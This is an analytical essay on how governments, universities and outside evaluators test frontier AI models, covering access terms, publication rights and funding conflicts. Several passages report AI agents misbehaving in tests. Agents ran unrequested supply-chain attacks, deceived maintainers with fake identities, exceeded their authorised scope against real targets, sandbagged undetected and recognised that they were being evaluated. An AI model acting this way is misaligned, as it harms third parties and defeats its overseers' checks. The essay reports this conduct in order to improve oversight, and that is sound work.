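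An admission is more credible if it harms the company and the company could have stayed silent. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack was damaging, but the company had less freedom to stay silent because the victim had already made the attack public and was investigating it. The Medicare email is better evidence of candour, despite the delay, because nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the breach. But even a damaging admission may be incomplete, and admitting one fault doesn't show that there are no others.

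Favourable results need more supporting evidence. Before a test, a company could tell the institute which model it will use, how much effort it will make, how many runs it will do and how it will count cheating, so that it could not pick the best of three runs unnoticed. It should also keep the full transcripts so that others can apply a different scoring rule, as METR did with Sol. Hugging Face set a useful example by including code and evidence from its own systems in its report on the attack.

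Companies should keep a similar record of incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A dated log would show when staff first noticed a problem and how long they took to report it. With such a log, OpenAI's late May observation might have reached the people who dealt with the incident in July. The investigators would also need the right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, except for details that would help an attacker.

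Until such arrangements exist, an institute can reasonably act faster on a company's warning than on its reassurance. If OpenAI reports a flaw in a government website, the agency should protect the site at once and check the details later, since a false alarm would only take the site offline for a few days. If a developer reports that its new model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the institute has time to ask how hard the developer tried to make it do so, and a false reassurance would do far more harm than a false alarm.

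## How public institutes test company models

An institute that runs its own tests doesn't have to ask the developer how many runs were left out. But it still needs the model, which developers in Britain and the US can refuse to provide. The developer therefore keeps some control over the result, even if government staff write every question.

### From agreement to report

Tests begin with a voluntary agreement, except in the EU, where the AI Office can demand access by law. Even after signing, a company may be able to leave out a particular model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in October 2024 that it had concentrated in its first year on models likely to match or surpass the best available, but it can ask for such a model only if it knows the model exists.

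The institute decides what it would like to test for. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* includes effects on society and models that act on their own online among its subjects for testing. A company could limit what the results cover by, for example, agreeing to tests of hacking but declining tests of whether its model deceives people.

The company then chooses which version to supply. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so an early test may miss abilities the model gains later, while a late test leaves little time to act on the findings. The company can also respond to an unwelcome result by pointing to differences between the tested and released versions. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated network. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that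 the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

The company also controls how much time testers have. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary access for up to 30 days before release (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), so a company may give less. In the AISI test that GPT-6.2 Astra passed, the older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per successful run. Twelve runs of that length would take about three weeks in sequence, or about two days in parallel if the company allowed enough simultaneous requests. A cap on simultaneous requests can therefore restrict a test as much as a short deadline can.

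Testers also need the company's permission to switch off a model's safeguards, since a model may refuse questions it could answer. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), says that Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. That is below the expert baseline of 80%, which OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. But Astra refused many of the questions, and counting refusals as correct raises its score to 90%. The true figure is probably in between, so a tester who ignored the refusals could have wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

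Reasoning traces, the text a model writes to itself while it works on a task, can show whether bad behaviour was a misunderstanding. AISI had access to Astra's traces and found that the model often considered whether a target was within the limits of the exercise and then attacked it anyway. A company can withhold traces for some or all of its models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had no access to the traces of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Traces are also becoming less useful. OpenAI found that Astra's were often shorter than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information.

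Training affects how testers should interpret a good score, but it is usually what they know least about. A model may stay within its limits because training made it generally careful, or because it practised on scenarios much like the test. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the system card to explain which of its tests it had built after training. An institute also needs to know which of its own questions were written after training, and only the company can tell it.

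The company has a legitimate say in how the institute works because the institute has to protect an unreleased model and whatever it learns about weapons or software flaws. After two incidents during outside tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it agrees on a test's scope and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review could make tests safer, but it could also give OpenAI grounds to refuse the most revealing ones.

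Testers normally give their findings to the company in private first, so that it can correct errors and repair flaws before attackers read about them. The company then decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as planned. It may also publish the findings before the institute does. OpenAI summarised AISI's findings on Astra in the system card on 3 September, 25 days before AISI published its own report, so the public first read about them in OpenAI's words. An institute could avoid this by insisting on the right to publish its own short summary on the day of release.

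### What is public about the agreements

The US institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding. These usually record what both sides intend without creating legally enforceable duties, so either company could probably withdraw with few legal consequences. The table compares the agreements with later arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Publishing results | Withdrawing |
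|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | Rights apparently not public | Terms apparently not public |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models, often with reduced safeguards, including for classified tests | Rights apparently not public | Terms apparently not public |
| UK arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Voluntary access and joint research | AISI publishes some results; whether companies can object is unclear | Terms apparently not public |
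| US voluntary testing framework, August 2026 | Models for up to 30 days before release | Neither side has to publish, or say that it took part | Voluntary; detailed terms unpublished |

AISI's public summaries of its arrangements with companies mostly describe what they work on together. In September 2025, AISI called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December and a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. The summaries don't make clear whether a company can delay or veto a report.

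AISI's publishing record suggests it has not always been able or willing to name companies. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI had tested 22 anonymised models but published only two detailed evaluations. It found jailbreaks for every model. Anonymous results show officials that the whole industry has a problem, but they don't help a hospital or bank choose between two products. AISI has, however, named models in its main cyber reports of 2026.

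Much less is known about the US framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 and that it covers tests of hacking ability. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble the tests already under way.

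The framework was still confidential on 10 September, when CBS News reported that neither the government nor a company had to publish results or reveal that a test had taken place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra because Sam Altman said so.

Homeland Security Newswire's commentary *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide which models the framework covers or what criteria the testers use. That distinction is fair, and publishing the criteria would also help smaller companies that the White House did not brief, which must otherwise decide whether to join a process they have never seen. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from concluding anything when no results are announced, since they may not know that a test took place.

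### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

Britain and the US agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. That autumn they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, they examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and tried to get around its safeguards.

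In the biology tests, the institutes gave the model specialist software for analysing genes and proteins, and it matched and sometimes outperformed human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Publicly available jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases, according to Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. This was worrying, but AISI noted that it was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models, so it did not show that Anthropic was unusually careless.

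Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later, on 19 November. There seems to be no public evidence that the test changed the release. Later tests of safeguards had clearer effects. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had fixed two vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from the US centre. Companies can act on a jailbreak more easily than on a finding that a model is too capable in biology, because they can often block a jailbreak without retraining the model or delaying its release.

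### Claude Mythos Preview and a harder test

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two kinds of hacking task and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One kind was "capture the flag", in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many.

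The other kind was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the model might succeed rarely or most of the time. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, so it would probably have scored better with a higher one.

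Passing such a test shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails might succeed with more time or better tools. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a model's demonstrated abilities as a lower bound. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which was about industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI rightly did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

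Neither simulation had defenders or penalised models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no planted route in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

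AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A misconfigured router let the models start with more access than AISI intended, so the prediction might have looked better without that mistake. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that the simulation had no human defenders and lacked one of Windows' security features. Even so, an institute that needs five months to build a test will struggle if many of its tests stop distinguishing between the best models on first use.

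These tests do not appear to have changed how either company released its model. When AISI published its results, Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks.

### GPT-6 Astra before release

AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions, rather than whether it could hack. It gave the model difficult security exercises in a simulation with no connection to real systems, where other language models generated the responses of the computers and websites. OpenAI's classifiers, filters that normally block hacking, were off. AISI then looked for supply-chain attacks by the model on targets outside the limits of the exercise. In these attacks, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use.

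Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody had asked for the attacks. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers or posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

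The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card gives results for two versions of the instructions. These apparently come from a separate set of runs, so they should not be compared with the 29.2%. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they more explicitly ruled it out, the rate fell by about 97%, to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. If that remaining rate held outside the simulation, a company that gave Astra 10,000 similar tasks would still expect about 40 attacks.

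Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no, so the 29.2% figure may overstate the risk under close supervision. The figure is more relevant to agents that run unsupervised.

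OpenAI's overview of the system card describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based on the company's own tests. AISI found the reverse in its simulation. Both results may be correct, because the tests presented different situations. But the AISI findings in the card include no figure for Sol, so readers on release day could not have noticed the conflict. AISI published the comparison in its own report more than three weeks later.

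OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing Astra. Its *Path to Astra* links the stronger safeguards to the company's own finding that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly attributed any change to AISI's test.

### What a test cannot settle

The main limitation of the Astra result, according to AISI, is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI also pointed to earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then acted against real targets, so a model's belief that its targets are fake is poor protection for real ones.

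Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in a sealed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing.

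More runs make a test's estimate more precise, but they don't stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. Apollo had three days with Astra, and in one of its tests the model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% of samples across Apollo's tests, and in 51% at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. For this reason, and because it had so little time, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model.

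A test result applies only to the version tested, with the tools and budget it had. The newer version of Mythos Preview had twice as many successes on The Last Ones as the earlier one, under the same product name. If a company can update a model after release without telling the institute, even a thorough test soon becomes outdated. Their agreement should specify which changes require another test, such as more training in a dangerous area or access to new tools.

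Testing before public release can also come too late. OpenAI's staff used Astra as a coding agent inside the company before customers could buy it, at first under restrictions. OpenAI never intended to sell the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face in July. To examine models before they can cause harm, an institute should test them by their first significant internal use, when an agent gets access to company systems or the internet. Companies might resist this, because it would reveal their research much earlier and might slow it down.

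### The UK institute's own incident

Tests by public institutes can also cause harm. In late July 2026, AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the companies' filters. In ten of the runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations or used real online services in ways AISI had not authorised. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions.

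| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Agents took an unsanctioned action in 8% of runs overall, but the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and only 3% for Sol. The runs were not independent, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would take such actions elsewhere. One agent left messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI says Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

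In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It was unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, according to a passage Willison quotes from the technical report.

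AISI accepts much of the responsibility. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training didn't need that instruction. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

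The problem also occurred outside government. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a private testing company, had accidentally left its models connected to the internet. In one of Irregular's exercises, the name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and the model broke into the real site.

General security monitoring alerted AISI on 28 July, when data left one of its machines through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI has since promised monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It also requires staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber tests. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the router mistake in that test distorted the results but did not put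 outsiders at risk.

Disclosure needs rules as well. On 3 August, six days after discovering the incident, AISI told OpenAI about Sol's actions, and it had published a public report by the next day. It notified GitHub before publishing and planned an independent review by METR. AISI was much faster than OpenAI, which took twelve weeks in the Medicare case, but both chose their own timing.

The lessons in AISI's report cover internet access, monitoring and test design, but do not include a deadline for warning the people affected. A reasonable rule would be to warn them within a day, tell the developer at the same time, and publish a first account within a week or two. An institute will find it easier to insist on prompt incident reports from companies if it has to meet the same deadlines.

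## How universities and outside evaluators take part

AISI plans to have METR review the incident in AISI's own tests, since an institute is no better than a company at judging its own mistakes. Universities and outside evaluators have skills that few governments can hire, and they can criticise both companies and institutes. But they usually have to get money and access to models from organisations they might want to criticise. Four common arrangements handle this problem in different ways.

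| Arrangement | Who pays | What researchers can use | Who chooses the question | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Members, mostly through their own staff time | Whatever members contribute | NIST, through six task groups | NIST approves statements about the consortium |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Governments, companies and philanthropists | Computing power, model access credits and AISI's experts | Researchers, within AISI's priorities | No published veto for funders |
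| AI Safety Fund | Four frontier developers and philanthropists | Released models only, at least in the first round | The fund, through its calls for proposals | Terms apparently not public |
| DualChem agreement | Scale AI and the US government each bear their own costs | Each other's staff and expertise | The government chose the subject | Terms apparently not public |

### The US research consortium

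NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium so that companies, universities and campaign groups could develop test methods together. NIST (2024) listed the first members that February, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, American University, the evaluator Apollo Research and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation. Each member signed a cooperative research agreement and paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*.

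The consortium grew to more than 280 organisations. At the original rate, their membership fees would total about $280,000 a year, enough to employ one or two specialists, so the members' own staff have to do most of the work. This probably favours large companies, because a developer can lend several engineers to a working group for months, while a university department may struggle to spare one professor.

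On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose to include innovation, AI adoption and the promotion of US technology. In the announcement, NIST credited the consortium with laying a foundation for AI measurement but named no finished guideline. In late July, NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests they had largely stopped. The consortium's six task groups include one that writes early drafts of standards, one that designs templates for documenting models, and a revived group on chemical and biological security.

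NIST decides what the task groups study and admits qualified applicants in the order they apply. NIST (2026) expects to review new applications about twice a year. These rules don't set a balance between companies and other members, so the mix depends on who applies.

Members may describe their role in public only in set wording, which includes a statement that NIST does not endorse products. This is a sensible way to keep companies from using NIST's name in advertisements. But the FAQs also instruct members to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. A professor who thought a task group had adopted a weak test might therefore need permission from NIST, which runs the group, before saying so in a newspaper. NIST may intend the rule only for articles about the consortium, and the FAQs do not mention research papers. A university should settle both points in writing before it signs.

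### Public grants with company money

The UK's Alignment Project pays for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about a fifth, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contribute, as do Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropic funders.

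AISI received more than 800 grant applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most about 7.5% of the total. The average grant was about £450,000. One went to economists at Yale and MIT for research with no obvious product, on how rules and incentives might keep an AI system under control.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes how AISI chose projects to fund. AISI's researchers reviewed short proposals and then helped each shortlisted team improve its plan. A separate panel assessed the final version, so the people who had helped a team did not judge its plan. But the guidance says each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decision. A company could use that right to favour work that helped its products, or to mark down a project likely to embarrass it.

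OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects AISI can fund. The timing supports this for the first round, because OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the proposals. Anthropic and Amazon were among the funders from the start, so this argument doesn't apply to them. AISI does not appear to have published which funders scored applications or whether their scores changed any result. It could settle the question of funder influence by publishing both.

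The advisers have conflicts of interest too. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists a Google DeepMind researcher among the advisory board's seven members. It describes another member, Zico Kolter, only as a Carnegie Mellon professor, although he joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the 60 grants. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. AISI says it considers conflicts from the first stage of review, and the board may have had no part in individual decisions. Still, AISI could easily publish a list of who withdrew from which decisions.

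Researchers own what they invent with the Alignment Project's funding and, in return, give the project a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The funders could therefore use the results, which is reasonable if the aim is to make commercial models safer. The terms are not negotiable. The document lists research papers among the acceptable results but has no rule on whether a funder may delay a paper's publication.

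The project suits quick work better than long investigations, since AISI recommended that projects last four to six months. Universities may also find it hard to plan around. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer, but by August UK AISI had written on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

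### The developers' own fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund has a little over $10 million. For comparison, the evaluator METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page.

The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The change removed a useful barrier between the developers and the money for "independent" research on their models, because the developers control the Forum.

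In April 2024 the AI Safety Fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached itself, and it supported only work on models already in use (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). This limit protects trade secrets but excludes research on internal models that can do harm before release, such as the one responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack.

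The second round was more open. On 11 December 2025, the Forum announced that 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, had received more than $5 million in total (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Four are universities (Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto). The other seven include Apollo Research, which is building tools to detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio, which tests whether agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Applications closed in January 2025, when Meridian still ran the fund, and the announcement does not say who made the final choice.

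Three of the 11 grantees, Apollo, SecureBio and the British firm Faculty, had agreed to evaluate, or begun evaluating, OpenAI or Anthropic by November 2026. They may simply be good at the work, which few organisations can do. But an evaluator that depends on the same few companies for grants, contracts and access has a lot to lose from a harsh report. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", a term broad enough to give its managers wide discretion over the questions.

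### DualChem

The US centre and the company Scale AI instead built a test together. They announced a cooperative research agreement in February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, appeared more than a year and a half later. It has 600 chemistry questions that either a legitimate chemist or an attacker might ask, such as how to make a molecule. Experts selected the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

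Scale ran about 30 models on DualChem. A typical model answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on each score is about four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The models also often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they had recognised a possible harmful use.

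DualChem usefully tells an institute what a model knows and whether it will say it, but it does not measure how much the model would help a novice, which the institute also needs to know. To measure that uplift, testers would have to compare novices who had the model with novices who did not. If novices scored 45% with a search engine and 55% with a model, the uplift would be ten percentage points, however well the model did by itself.

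Scale says the government chose chemistry as the risk to test, but Scale built the test and ran the models. It also sells training data and testing services to AI developers, including Meta, which bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Scale therefore has reason to avoid offending its customers, but also to make the problem look serious enough that governments will buy more tests. Its policy head told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. A US agency cannot pay its partner under a cooperative research agreement, so Scale would have to make its money elsewhere.

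DualChem's questions are kept secret, but this protects the test less if people who know them also prepare training data for developers, because similar material could reach a model unintentionally. CAISSI could check for this by writing some questions itself, never showing them to Scale, and seeing whether models do much worse on them than on the rest. It should also get publication rights in writing, because US law allows an agency to withhold results from such agreements for up to five years.

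### What company money does to academic research

Many academics who might check company evidence have taken company money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined AI faculty at four North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received support from large technology companies. The sample was small and covered only leading universities. The study also did not test whether the money changed anyone's conclusions, so it is weaker evidence of bias than the drug and tobacco studies.

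Company money probably affects which questions researchers ask more than which answers they report. Without falsifying anything, a professor who hopes for more computing credits next year can study how to make a chatbot more truthful instead of how the company handles incidents. A rule requiring authors to disclose their funding would not show which studies researchers chose not to do.

Refusing company money can also limit what a university is able to study. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A university that wants to study the best models now has to use a company's product on the company's terms, unless an open-weight model is good enough for its research. Public computing grants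 help cover the cost of research but don't give researchers access to companies' unreleased models.

### Protection for good-faith testing

A researcher can test a commercial model without special access, but doing so may break the company's terms of service. The company cannot easily tell a scientist asking for nerve agent instructions from an attacker, so it may close both accounts. The researcher then loses the project, and perhaps access to the product for other work.

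*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to outside researchers. A company would agree not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules on disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could decide who qualifies, so that companies could not favor friendly researchers.

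US law only partly protects outside researchers who test AI systems. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research as computer hacking. Companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racist answers or dangerous medical advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on circumventing digital locks, largely because it traced researchers' difficulties to company accounts and terms, obstacles the companies could remove themselves, rather than to the ban.

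A company's promise not to sue researchers would be incomplete if it let the company keep their findings secret, as some jailbreak reward programmes do. Good-faith rules should therefore allow a researcher to report a serious flaw to a public institute and the developer at the same time, and to publish it after the developer has had a set period to fix it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to inviting in outside evaluators and giving them access comparable to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can watch a model during training and ask staff about it, while a conventional test only shows how the finished model behaves.

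The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. They feared that staff would carry secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, which might discourage people from speaking frankly to the evaluators. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

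Anthropic became more flexible within days, and later in October it gave six METR staff employee-level access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
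|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Whether models might secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Narrower | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
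| Publication | No company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Needs Anthropic's approval | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms are much better than those for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve the report. Apollo's terms have a significant gap because it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that colleagues noticed agents using an unauthorised message board weeks before an attack. If OpenAI would not confirm this and the logs were missing, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions.

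Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but considers it short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives evaluators "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on the task, which is less than employee-level access. The company presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and does not mention Altman's earlier promise.

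The companies choose their evaluators and, in at least one case, pay them. Anthropic funds the work of its first named embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Faculty would not meet. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits use their own money, which would make them less dependent on the company, though it could still decline to invite them back.

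Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank does not choose its examiners, and they report to an authority that can act on what they find. The announced terms mainly cover what evaluators may tell the public. They do not appear to give METR or Apollo a right to show their unredacted findings to CAISSI or AISI, whose staff could read them without exposing them to competitors.

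It is too early to judge the results of employee-level access. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without such access. Shorter visits can also be productive. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, in work published on 22 October, before OpenAI's new agreements. The companies' worry about leaks also has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key was only for public models.

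### Separating the funders from the findings

Air pollution research shows how companies can pay for outside evaluation without choosing the evaluators. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute since 1980, traditionally in about equal shares. The EPA sets the emission limits that vehicle makers have to meet, so each had reason to distrust research that the other controlled.

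The institute divides the work between two committees of scientists. A research committee selects and oversees the studies. A review committee, which had no part in selecting the studies, assesses each finished one and publishes its comments alongside the results. Sponsors can suggest subjects, but they cannot pick the scientists or suppress findings.

The institute's best-known test began in the 1990s, when two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths and the EPA used them to justify stricter limits. Industry groups demanded the underlying data, which included confidential medical information. The institute arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the data under confidentiality rules, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. An AI company's training records raise a similar problem, because reviewers may need to see evidence that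 should not be made public.

Carmakers have also shown what can happen without this separation. In 2014 a research group funded by Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW commissioned an experiment in which monkeys breathed diluted diesel exhaust. The Volkswagen in the experiment had software that reduced its emissions during tests. An AI developer that gave evaluators a model specially prepared for testing would be doing much the same.

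A similar institute for AI could pool company fees with public money, fix its budget for several years and appoint evaluators itself. Fees could depend on revenue or computing power, so that a company could not cut its fees in response to a bad report. The board would need members whom neither the companies nor the government could remove over a finding, because a government that promotes its AI industry also has an interest in favorable findings.

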